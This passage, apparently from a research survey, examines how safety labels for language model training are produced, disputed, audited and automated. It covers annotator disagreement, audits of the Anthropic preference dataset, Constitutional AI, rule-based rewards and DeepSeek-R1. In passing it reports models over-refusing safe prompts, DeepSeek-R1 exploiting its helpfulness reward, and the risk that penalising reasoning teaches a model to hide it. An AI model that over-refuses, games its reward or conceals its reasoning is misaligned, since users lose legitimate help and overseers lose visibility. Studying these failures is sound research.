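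With so many labels, we can see how much a small panel's verdict depends on who is on it. If 60 per cent of annotators consider a response unsafe, a random panel of five will have a "safe" majority about 32 per cent of the time.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited roughly balanced numbers of annotators across age and ethnic groups, then measured how much the members of each group agreed with one another. Latine annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did on a standard reliability statistic. When the researchers instead counted how many people chose their group's most popular answer, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. The group with the most agreement therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows which group is more likely to call a response unsafe.

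DICES also records people's own impressions. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that reuses the larger set, gives the overall question as "do you perceive it to be unsafe overall for any reason?" Two people can answer that question differently and still apply a company's written policy the same way.

Background also predicts individual judgements poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, according to their own values. A language model had written versions of each request ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and the researchers chose prompts mostly from the middle of that range.

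Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when the researchers included combinations of traits. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Li and colleagues note that traits could never have explained much, because most of the variation was between prompts. Even so, a developer that recruits one person from each group may not capture the range of opinion.

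### Working out each annotator's rules

Knowing who disagreed doesn't tell developers what rules each annotator was following. Asking annotators to explain every label takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a way to infer each person's rules from the labels they have already given.

First, GPT-4o lists the words and phrases in a dataset that are relevant to safety. The researchers merge these into broader concepts, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition". This produced 483 concepts for the BeaverTails dataset. Next, software marks which concepts each text contains, but not whether they are harmful. Finally, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead a particular annotator to choose "unsafe". It predicts "safe" unless one of these appears.

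Because every annotator's model uses the same concepts, the researchers can compare the rules directly. They tested this with two annotators simulated by GPT-4o. "Alice" treated content about weapons as safe, and "Bob" treated content about drugs as safe. The researchers recovered this difference from the labels alone.

The paper's headline claim is that these models predict an annotator's labels with over 80 per cent accuracy, but its detailed results are more mixed. For five language models acting as annotators, accuracy was 71 to 83 per cent on BeaverTails' drugs and weapons category and 74 to 80 per cent on WildGuard's data. On BeaverTails, the version with explicit rules missed 22 to 53 per cent of the texts that these annotators marked unsafe. The inferred rules therefore describe only roughly how an annotator decides.

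The researchers then applied the method to the human labels in the main DICES set. They compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to the labels of trust and safety experts, and found three patterns:

- Some annotators marked a reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. The researchers classed this as misreading the task.
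- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough.
- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the policy also left open.

They also fitted a model to each demographic group's majority labels. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators thought this was unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Annotators with a college education labelled this unsafe, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

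The method shows what people disagree about, but the researchers still had to decide why. Someone who thinks a friendly reply to a hateful user is itself unsafe would produce much the same labels as someone who misread the task. The instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement, since Aroyo and colleagues describe the task sometimes as judging the conversation and sometimes as judging its last turn. The analysis also appears to include labels from the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, because its total of 43,050 labels equals 350 conversations times 123 annotators. Careless work may therefore have produced some of the inferred rules.

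A developer could use the method to find rules worth discussing, then ask the relevant annotators how they understood the task. That would take much less time than asking every annotator to explain every label.

### Do annotators agree with themselves?

A person who holds a different view should still hold it when they see the same item again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels fail this test and don't reflect a preference at all. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical prompt and response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

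Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, and they would exclude those labels. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, which they would try to avoid by asking better questions. For instance, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases suggested confusion or inattention, which they would address by fixing the task or screening annotators. One suggested a real but unsettled opinion, and they would train on that label. The researchers sorted the cases by their own interpretation, and because they looked only at inconsistent ratings, their counts can't show how common each kind is overall.

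PluriHarms found that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers had to test consistency indirectly.

Three language models sorted the prompts into harm themes, and the researchers kept only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator, they measured how much the ratings varied within a theme that had at least five prompts, then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary about as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts, which the researchers took as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the annotators at the median ratio and simulated votes by panels of five, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful".

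The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. But the appendix doesn't quite match the headline figure of nearly one label in five changing. Using only the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 per cent), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine the two comparisons. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed about one label in nine.

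More seriously, the consistency test can make annotators look inconsistent for drawing sensible distinctions within a theme. Suppose some prompts about self-harm come from worried parents and others ask for methods. An annotator who rates them all 90 will look consistent, while one who rates the parents' prompts 10 and the others 95 will not. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher ratings, since treating a whole theme as dangerous lowers the ratio and raises the average.

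PluriHarms also exaggerates how often labels would change in ordinary data, because so many of its prompts are borderline. Its annotators used their own values, so the result doesn't show how stable labels would be under a written policy. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. A useful control would be to remove a random half of the annotators and count how many labels change.

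Repeating items directly is a better test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats can expose careless or unstable answers, but not an annotator who misunderstands a rule the same way every time.

### Majority vote, adjudication or the full spread

If three of five annotators label a response safe and two label it unsafe, a majority vote records "safe", just as it would if all five had labeled it safe. This works well when the dissent comes from random mistakes, but when a minority shares a view, the vote consistently discards it. In DICES, rules inferred for most demographic groups identified responses that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

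*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* suggests adding those groups' rules to the majority's, so that a response counts as unsafe if it breaks any of them. This protects people whose concerns the majority would miss. But added rules can only increase the number of responses labeled unsafe, so a group that thinks the majority is too cautious can't get any response relabeled as safe. Training on the resulting labels would probably increase over-refusal.

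In adjudication against policy, the adjudicator chooses the label that follows from the guideline, regardless of how many annotators chose it. This suits disputes caused by an unclear rule, because the decision can become an example for later cases. It works less well when the policy doesn't settle the case, since the adjudicator may then rely on their own values even though the decision is recorded as an application of the policy.

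The developer could also keep the disagreement in the data by recording that 40 per cent of annotators found the response unsafe. A model can learn to predict that share, and the developer can choose a threshold for action, such as reviewing anything above 30 per cent. But if the two dissenters misread the task, the 40 per cent is an error rate, so the share is meaningful only if everyone answered the same question.

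It therefore makes sense to deal with carelessness, unclear rules and ambiguous prompts first, and to keep the spread of labels for the disputes that remain. In capability data, many of these disputes will be about style, and a product can let users choose between short and long answers. Safety disputes are harder to leave to the user, because the person at risk is often someone else.

### Binding labels to a policy

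There is a good case for basing safety labels on the written policy. The public can criticise a policy and hold the developer responsible for it, which is much harder with the average opinion of a vendor's freelancers. Those freelancers aren't a representative sample of the people the model will affect, so a majority among them has no special authority. With a policy, a response's label also doesn't depend on which five people saw it.

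A policy can itself be wrong, as Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children were. If a developer treats every objection as a misreading of the rules, as Surge AI's guidance tended to do, it loses evidence that people disagree with the policy.

The developer can set the training label according to its policy and still record whose judgement it overruled. For each disputed item, it would keep every original label, each annotator's reason, the version of the guideline and the adjudicator's decision. If the policy later changes, the developer can use these records to find the cases to reconsider. It can also check whether the same people are repeatedly overruled. If annotators from one community are overruled on most disputes about slurs against that community, the policy or the adjudicators may be missing something.

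Such a check requires personal information, which annotators should be free to withhold. In DICES, they signed a consent form, described their backgrounds after finishing the work and could decline to answer any question. A developer with a small team has to be more careful, because an ethnic group and an age range together may be enough to identify one person.

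## What errors do audits find in finished datasets?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's records of disputed labels, but they can audit a dataset once it is public. An auditor relabels a sample under a stated standard and compares the new labels with the old. The comparison shows where the labels differ, but not which are correct. Preference data has no ground truth to check labels against, so *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, evaluates each method by how well models perform after training on the cleaned data.

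Several groups have audited the dataset of helpfulness and red-team comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. Developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

### Reversed labels

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times. They kept a pair if GPT-4 gave the same answer at least three times, whether or not it matched the original label. They removed pairs if GPT-4 split two to two, the responses were identical, or one response was empty. They also told GPT-4 not to choose if both responses were toxic or harmful, and removed some pairs as toxic.

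The percentages below come from their published counts. "Online" responses came from models that Anthropic had already trained with RLHF.

| Part of the dataset | Pairs | GPT-4 agreed | GPT-4 reversed the label | Toxic | Other removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 76,256 | 67.8% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Harmless test set | 2,307 | 34.6% | 21.0% | 39.1% | 5.2% |
| Helpful test set | 2,341 | 72.9% | 23.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
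| Helpful test set, online | 1,134 | 51.5% | 42.2% | 0.5% | 5.7% |

Online pairs may have a high reversal rate because their responses were closer in quality. The training set has fewer than half of the dataset's roughly 161,000 training pairs, and its low share of toxic pairs suggests it includes little red-team data.

People who re-labelled a smaller sample reversed about the same share of labels. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had three members of their lab judge 160 pairs of responses, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Unlike the original annotators, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad. By majority vote, they preferred the originally rejected response in 25 per cent of pairs and called both bad in another 25 per cent. The margin of error on each figure is about 7 points.

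Some of the reversals corrected obvious mistakes. In one conversation about date ideas, a user liked the idea of board games and asked for other recommendations. The originally chosen response offered to invent a custom game, while the rejected one suggested dancing, a hike or cooking together.

But a reversal rate of about a quarter doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels were wrong. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, so a new panel would reverse many labels even if everyone had worked carefully. The order of the responses may also have affected GPT-4's judgements. The prompt that Liu and colleagues published always puts the originally chosen response first, and language models can favour a response because of its position. Swapping the order in two of the four runs would have been a simple check for this.

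### Harmless answers that weren't acceptable

A pair can have the right label and still be poor training data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined about 4,200 responses that Anthropic's dataset treats as the harmless choice, a tenth of the total. They sorted them into three groups:

- Acceptable (11.8 per cent): the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
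- Unhelpful (44.5 per cent): the response was harmless only because the model failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense.
- Harmful (43.7 per cent): the model answered the harmful request or expressed a harmful opinion about a minority group.

The researchers labelled each conversation only once, so they couldn't measure how consistently they applied these categories. But the figures are consistent with Anthropic's admission that its red-team data rarely included a good reply to a harmful request.

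Most of the harmful responses weren't labelling errors. In one conversation that Yeh and colleagues examined, a user plans to rob a neighbour at night, and both of the replies being compared help with the plan. Even when an annotator correctly picks the worse reply, the other becomes the "harmless" choice.

How much damage harmful preferred responses do depends on the training method. A reward model is trained only to score one reply above the other, and that ranking may be correct even if both replies are harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues followed a standard DPO recipe that first fine-tunes the model on the preferred responses as demonstrations. If their sample is representative, more than two-fifths of the demonstrations from the red-team data were harmful.

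The prompts also varied in severity, because Anthropic had not defined harm for its red-teamers. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the model would write with alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels.

Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no previous safety training and tested them on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe. After training on helpfulness data alone, the models refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, they refused 44 to 63 per cent of unsafe prompts, but also 16 to 34 per cent of safe ones.

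Some of those refusals may have been expressions of confusion, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which models also use when they fail to understand a question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of the outputs of a GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 per cent after training on helpfulness data alone. The model may have learned to use the word from unhelpful responses that annotators had preferred to toxic ones.

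The refusal rate also varied with the group mentioned in the prompt. The GPT-2 model refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 per cent of those that mentioned older people. The researchers suspected that the model had linked certain identities with harm, because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team data.

In one audit, researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. The GPT-2 model's refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 34 to 23 per cent, but its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61 to 49 per cent. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from having less safety data. One of the other two models refused slightly more safe prompts after the filtering.

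### Which values the conversations contain

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset for the human values its conversations express. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items into seven categories they had developed from philosophy and ethics journals.

| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
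| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. The chosen and rejected versions had almost identical proportions of each label. Wisdom and knowledge, for example, made up 33.84 per cent of the chosen versions and 33.71 per cent of the rejected ones.

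The two versions of a conversation are identical up to the last response, and the classifier read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so in long conversations it may never have reached the response that differed. The shares therefore describe what people talked about more than what annotators preferred, and they don't show that annotators were indifferent to values. A reward model learns from the annotators' preferences.

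A conversation's category does not show that the response upheld the value. The justice category, for example, includes a conversation in which a user asks how to buy a slave and the model replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" Obi and colleagues learned more from reading the conversations than from counting them. They found several unethical responses that annotators had chosen, including one that went along with a user who wanted to make society "less beneficial to women".

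### Does cleaning the data improve the model?

Liu and colleagues trained two models with DPO, first on the original data and then on their cleaned version. Starling-34B, an existing reward model, scored the results. Cleaning raised the average score by 0.8 points on harmlessness prompts for both models, and by 0.3 to 0.4 points on helpfulness prompts.

The size of this improvement is hard to judge because reward scores have no natural unit. Starling was also trained on AI feedback, so it may share GPT-4's preferences. Human comparisons of the two versions of each model would have been stronger evidence.

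The researchers tested ten existing reward models on the cleaned test sets but did not retrain any on the cleaned data. Accuracy on the mixed set ranged from 46 to 80 per cent, which measures agreement with GPT-4 because GPT-4 had supplied the labels. They also used four of the reward models for reinforcement learning, and the more accurate ones generally produced better chat models. This is a good reason to check a reward model before using it, but it doesn't show that cleaning the data would have made the weaker ones more accurate.

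Other researchers have used models to find suspicious labels. Yeh and colleagues describe removing pairs where a committee of reward models disagreed with the human label, and report that models trained on the remaining data did significantly better. Such filtering could also remove legitimate minority views. *RLTHF* (2025) instead has people correct the labels that a model identifies as probably wrong, so a person still decides.

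### Re-annotating difficult prompts

The AIMS study by Ferrao and colleagues tests the value of corrected labels more cleanly, though for safety classifiers rather than chat models. Its annotators labelled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix as safe or harmful, and disagreed with the original labels on 27.5 per cent of them. They changed 15.2 per cent of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3 per cent from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, which often hide a harmful request inside a story or role play, they changed 18.7 per cent from safe to harmful.

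The researchers chose prompts that classifiers find hard, so 27.5 per cent is not WildGuardMix's overall error rate. One appendix describes the sample as a strong safety classifier's mistakes, while the main text describes it as prompts on which a group of classifiers was uncertain. Either method would find far more disputed labels than a random sample. If a tenth of a dataset were this hard and 2 per cent of the remaining labels were wrong, the overall error rate would be below 5 per cent, even if every changed label in the hard part had been an error.

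Many of the changes may not have been corrections, because the AIMS annotators often disagreed with one another on these prompts too. Only 225 of the 1,275 prompts had more than one annotator, so most new labels rest on one person's judgement.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained a classifier on the same prompts, changing only the annotations. They measured F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of harmful prompts the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

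| Training annotations | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Original WildGuardMix labels | 0.800 |
| New human labels | 0.811 |
| New human labels and notes on the user's intent | 0.822 |

The new labels seem to have helped, but 0.011 is a small gain after changing more than a quarter of the labels. For another classifier in the paper, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about that far on either side of the score. Repeating the training several times would show whether the gain is reliable. The second increase came from giving the classifier extra information, in notes that explained what each user was trying to achieve.

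These results apply only partly to preference data, because a WildGuardMix prompt label describes the request, while a preference compares responses. Changing a prompt's label from safe to harmful could reverse the preference if one response refuses and the other complies, but it may not change the preference if both refuse. Errors in prompt labels could also affect training directly in a system like Llama 2's, which depended on prompt tags.

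Disguised requests therefore probably cause errors in preference data too, but the error rate and the gain from fixing them may differ. Ferrao and colleagues do not claim that their gains would carry over unchanged to complete assistants.

### Do safety and capability errors differ?

The clearest difference between the harmless and helpful data in Anthropic's dataset is how often both responses in a pair were toxic. GPT-4 classified both as toxic in 39 per cent of harmless test pairs and fewer than 1 per cent of helpful ones. Replacing the annotator wouldn't fix these pairs, because they need a better response. Capability data can have the same weakness when both responses are false or irrelevant. Meta's practice of letting annotators edit the response they chose would help with both kinds of data.

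GPT-4 reversed the labels on a similar share of pairs in the harmless and helpful test sets. Among the pairs that the researchers kept, however, it reversed 38 per cent of the harmless labels and 24 per cent of the helpful ones. The harmless labels look less reliable by that measure, though GPT-4 was also applying a different standard from the original annotators.

None of these audits measures the harm from safety and capability errors on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula penalises a reversed label in the same way whatever its subject, so any difference in harm comes from what the model does afterwards. A capability error might teach a model to repeat itself about board games, while a safety error might teach it to help a burglar or to refuse harmless questions about an ethnic group. Safety errors like these can plainly do more harm, but a wrong medicine dose in capability data could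 be worse than any of these examples.

### What an auditor can't decide without the guideline

Auditors can find some errors without consulting the annotation guidelines. The training set that Liu and colleagues cleaned contained 548 pairs of identical responses and 54 pairs with an empty response, which are useless whatever Anthropic's instructions said. Auditors can also check dates and calculations.

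Other disagreements arise because GPT-4 and the annotators followed different instructions. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but Anthropic's annotators had judged only one or the other. An annotator asked only about helpfulness could correctly prefer working instructions for picking a lock, and GPT-4 could correctly reverse that choice under its own instructions. In the red-team data, GPT-4 might choose a useful reply over nonsense that annotators had accepted as less harmful. The audit counts both cases as reversals, though neither annotator made a mistake.

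Even the original guideline wouldn't settle every case, because Anthropic left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to its annotators. Yeh and colleagues examined pairs on which people disagreed and attributed 37 per cent of the disagreements to different thresholds, 29 per cent to different criteria, 28 per cent to subjective questions and only 2 per cent to clear mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators may have had no real preference. If so, an auditor has no preference to recover.

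If the original guidelines are available, auditors could label the sample twice, first under those guidelines and then under their own. Differences between the original labels and the auditors' first set would point to mistakes or unclear guidelines. Differences between the auditors' two sets would show how much of the apparent error comes from changing the standard.

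## What changes when a model applies the guidelines?

A developer can have a model apply the written rules from the start, instead of using one to recheck people's labels afterwards. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, in which Anthropic trained an assistant on human judgements of helpfulness and AI feedback on harmlessness.

### Constitutional AI

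The "constitution" was a set of 16 short principles about harm, which the researchers admit they chose ad hoc. They used the principles in two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The new answer advises against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The model rewrote its answer to each prompt four times, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

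In the second stage, a model replaced the annotators who compare responses. The researchers gave it two responses to a harmful prompt, A and B, and one principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. They recorded the probability it gave each response, not just which one it preferred. If it gives A a probability of 70 per cent, a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on that label learns to score A about 0.85 higher than B. A label that records only "A" would keep widening the gap. The probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels.

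Letting the model reason step by step improved its judgement but made it almost certain of every choice. The assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the label probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, which caps the target gap at about 0.41.

The final reward model learned from 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by an AI and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people. People also contributed to the harmlessness data by writing 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

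Anthropic replaced the human harm labels for several reasons. People can read 16 principles and see what a model is being trained to do, which they can't do with tens of thousands of labels. Researchers could also change the objective without collecting new human labels. The company's earlier labelers had rewarded evasive replies, and the researchers wanted an assistant that explained its objections. They also expected that people would eventually need AI help to supervise models that outperform them.

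These reasons don't explain why people kept judging helpfulness. Bai and colleagues write that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both qualities, but that they used only AI labels for harmlessness to show that the technique worked. The split is therefore not evidence that models judge harm better than helpfulness.

Annotators who compared the finished assistants found the one trained on AI harm labels less harmful than one trained on human harm labels. But for these comparisons, the researchers told annotators to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier red-team task, which did not use that rule. Collecting new human labels under the 16 principles would have been a fairer test.

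Too much training on the AI labels made the assistant preachy, and it told people asking harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

### Rule-Based Rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to Constitutional AI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* and describe a more specific method they developed at OpenAI. They also found that human annotators fill gaps in a guideline with their own assumptions. When ranking responses about self-harm, some annotators favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

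The method starts with a policy that sorts requests into kinds and assigns each a type of response. The researchers used a simplified policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under this policy, the model should comply with some requests, refuse others with a short apology, and decline more gently when someone may be at risk of self-harm. The policy predates OpenAI's safe completions.

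Next, the researchers broke the policy into propositions, which are statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true. The researchers had noticed that models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they score a response against a long policy. The reward is then

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

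where each p is a probability from the grader and each w is the weight of that proposition. The helpfulness score comes from an ordinary reward model, trained on human preferences that include no unsafe requests.

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's door. The policy treats this as criminal advice and requires a brief refusal. The table compares three possible responses using invented numbers and four propositions, although the real system had 20 inputs for requests of this type.

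| | Short refusal | Insulting refusal | Working steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologises (weight 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Refuses (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Judges the user (weight −1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gives the instructions (weight −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Sum from the rules | 1.45 | 0.15 | −2.70 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Total reward | 1.75 | 0.65 | −0.70 |

The response with working steps would easily rank first on helpfulness alone, but the rules rank it last. They also rank one refusal above the other, though both would get the same safe-or-unsafe label.

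The weights come from synthetic comparisons, not human labels. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four responses with specified qualities. For a request like the one about the lock, these would be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The policy determines their ranking. Fitting, which takes a few minutes on a laptop, adjusts the weights until every better response scores at least 1 point higher than every worse one. If the weight for judging the user were −0.5, the insulting refusal would score 1.10, only 0.65 below the short one, so fitting would make the weight more negative.

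The researchers labelled each proposition as true or false by hand for 518 responses, then reworded the grader's instructions until its answers matched their labels well. The largest grader was right about 94 per cent of the time and the smallest about 44 per cent. Models trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

The system also has to use automatic labels to pick the right set of rules for each prompt. People chose a different response type for about 15 per cent of the prompts it had marked for compliance. For those prompts, even an accurate grader would reward the model for answering a request that people thought it should refuse.

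### Results against human safety data

For comparison, annotators who had worked under similar instructions for months rated four responses to each of the same prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues trained one model on this data and another with the rule-based rewards. Members of the research team then judged the models' responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Responses without forbidden content | Legitimate requests not refused |
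|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model has the best balance if both columns count equally, as they do in the paper's headline score, but a developer more worried about harmful answers might prefer the model trained on human data. Only 70 of the 353 test prompts called for a refusal. If the first column covers all 353, as the paper's definition suggests, the rule-based model could have failed on about one in seven of those 70. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, three automatic checks found forbidden content in 4 to 5 per cent of the rule-based model's responses, compared with 0.2 to 1.2 per cent for the model trained on human data.

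The human-data model refused too often partly because of its annotation guideline. The first version of the model refused every legitimate request in the evaluation. The guideline had asked annotators for varied responses but didn't say how often to include a needless refusal and rate it low. Only a third of the legitimate prompts had one, so the reward model hardly learned that refusing them was wrong. The researchers added refusals by hand and retrained the model. A better guideline from the start might have narrowed the gap further, so the experiment is weak evidence that people judge safety less well than models do.

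Among smaller versions of the models, the rule-based one also did worse on style. On requests that the models should refuse, 77 per cent of its responses had the ideal style, compared with 94 per cent for the model trained on human data.

Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to use for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where it is hard to list the qualities that make a response good. Expert-written rubrics are an attempt to list these qualities for capability data. In the safety experiments, the helpfulness score still came from human preferences.

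### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

By 2025, the developers of a leading open model were also using a model to judge helpfulness. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Programs checked its answers in mathematics, coding and logic. For general requests, the researchers trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

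The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses compared by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The instructions for DeepSeek-V3 resembled a short annotation guideline. It had to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in both responses, and then consider whether they were helpful, relevant and concise. If a request was ambiguous, it had to prefer asking for clarification over guessing.

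DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average preference. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar overall. These steps reduce position and length bias, but they don't correct a mistake that DeepSeek-V3 makes every time.

The safety model learned from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under a written guideline. Guo and colleagues don't state whether people or a model assigned these labels. Their supplementary material instead describes the data for both reward models as ranked responses.

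The helpfulness model scored only the final answer because the researchers wanted to reward usefulness to the user without interfering with the reasoning, which can be messy and still lead to a good answer. The safety model also scored the reasoning, because harmful content can appear there even if the final answer leaves it out.

Later evidence supports scoring both a model's reasoning and its final answer. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges score both for 15 models under 20 safety principles. For all 15, the reasoning was riskier on average than the final answers, but by at most 0.03 points on a 5-point scale, because most responses were harmless at both stages. In one case, a user asked how to poison someone's food, and the model's reasoning covered dosage and how to mask the taste before the model refused in its final answer.

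Whether users see a model's harmful reasoning depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, the company hides their full reasoning partly because it may include thoughts about answers that would break the rules. Penalising harmful reasoning could teach a model to stop writing it down while still giving the same answers, and reviewers would then learn less from reading the model's reasoning.

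Each general prompt in DeepSeek's training belonged to either the helpfulness or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the response. Llama 2 used prompt tags in a similar way, but a threshold could override them. A parent's question about a painkiller dose would probably be in the helpfulness set, so the only protection against a dangerous answer would be DeepSeek-V3's ability to detect the mistake.

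The researchers also found that the model learned to exploit the helpfulness reward. As its reward rose, its results on competitive programming problems fell. They therefore used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

### Published behaviour documents as grading rules

The Model Spec covers many of the same topics as an annotation guideline, but it also ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its most basic rules, but a user can override a style default just by implying that they want something different. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the default against swearing. A grader using the Model Spec therefore needs to see the whole conversation, including any instructions from the company whose app the user is on.

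The document lists a wrong medicine dose as an error in carrying out a task, separately from the harm a model can do by following dangerous instructions. Both can injure someone, but a grader needs medical knowledge to recognise a wrong dose and has to judge the request to recognise dangerous instructions.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, but says that they don't fully do so yet and that the public version may leave out some details. Its overview doesn't explain whether people or models grade the training data. Project Lily and Anthropic's September system card show that people were still involved in 2026, but neither gives the share of labels that come from people. It therefore isn't clear whether models now do more of the grading for safety or for capability.

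DeepSeek has published rules that a model applies in its chat service, not to training data. If a user's message contains a word from a watch list, DeepSeek-V3 checks the conversation against 11 standards, and the service can withdraw the response. The standards prohibit advice on crime, predictions of a stock market crash within six months, and instructions for getting around network restrictions. In DeepSeek's own tests, these checks cut R1's unsafe responses from 25.2 to 8.5 per cent, while its refusals rose from 5.6 to 27.3 per cent.

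### What people still do

| Project | Who judged helpfulness | Who judged safety | People's work on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Annotators | A model applying 16 principles | Writing principles, examples and many of the prompts |
| Mu and colleagues, 2024 | Annotators | A model checking propositions | Writing the policy and labelling 518 responses |
| Guo and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Not stated | Writing test questions and checking a sample of an AI judge's verdicts |

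As graders take over routine labelling, people move to writing the rules, labelling test sets and checking the graders. Fewer people are exposed to disturbing material, but each decision has a larger effect. A badly worded proposition affects every response the grader scores, whereas an annotator who misreads a rule spoils only their own labels. A correction applies just as widely as soon as the developer reruns the grader.

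With a single grader, developers also can't see the disagreements that show where a policy is unclear or contested. If the grader gives a 60 per cent probability that a joke is offensive, that figure expresses the model's uncertainty, not the share of people who would be offended. Developers who want to know how opinion is divided still have to ask several people.

### How to check a grader

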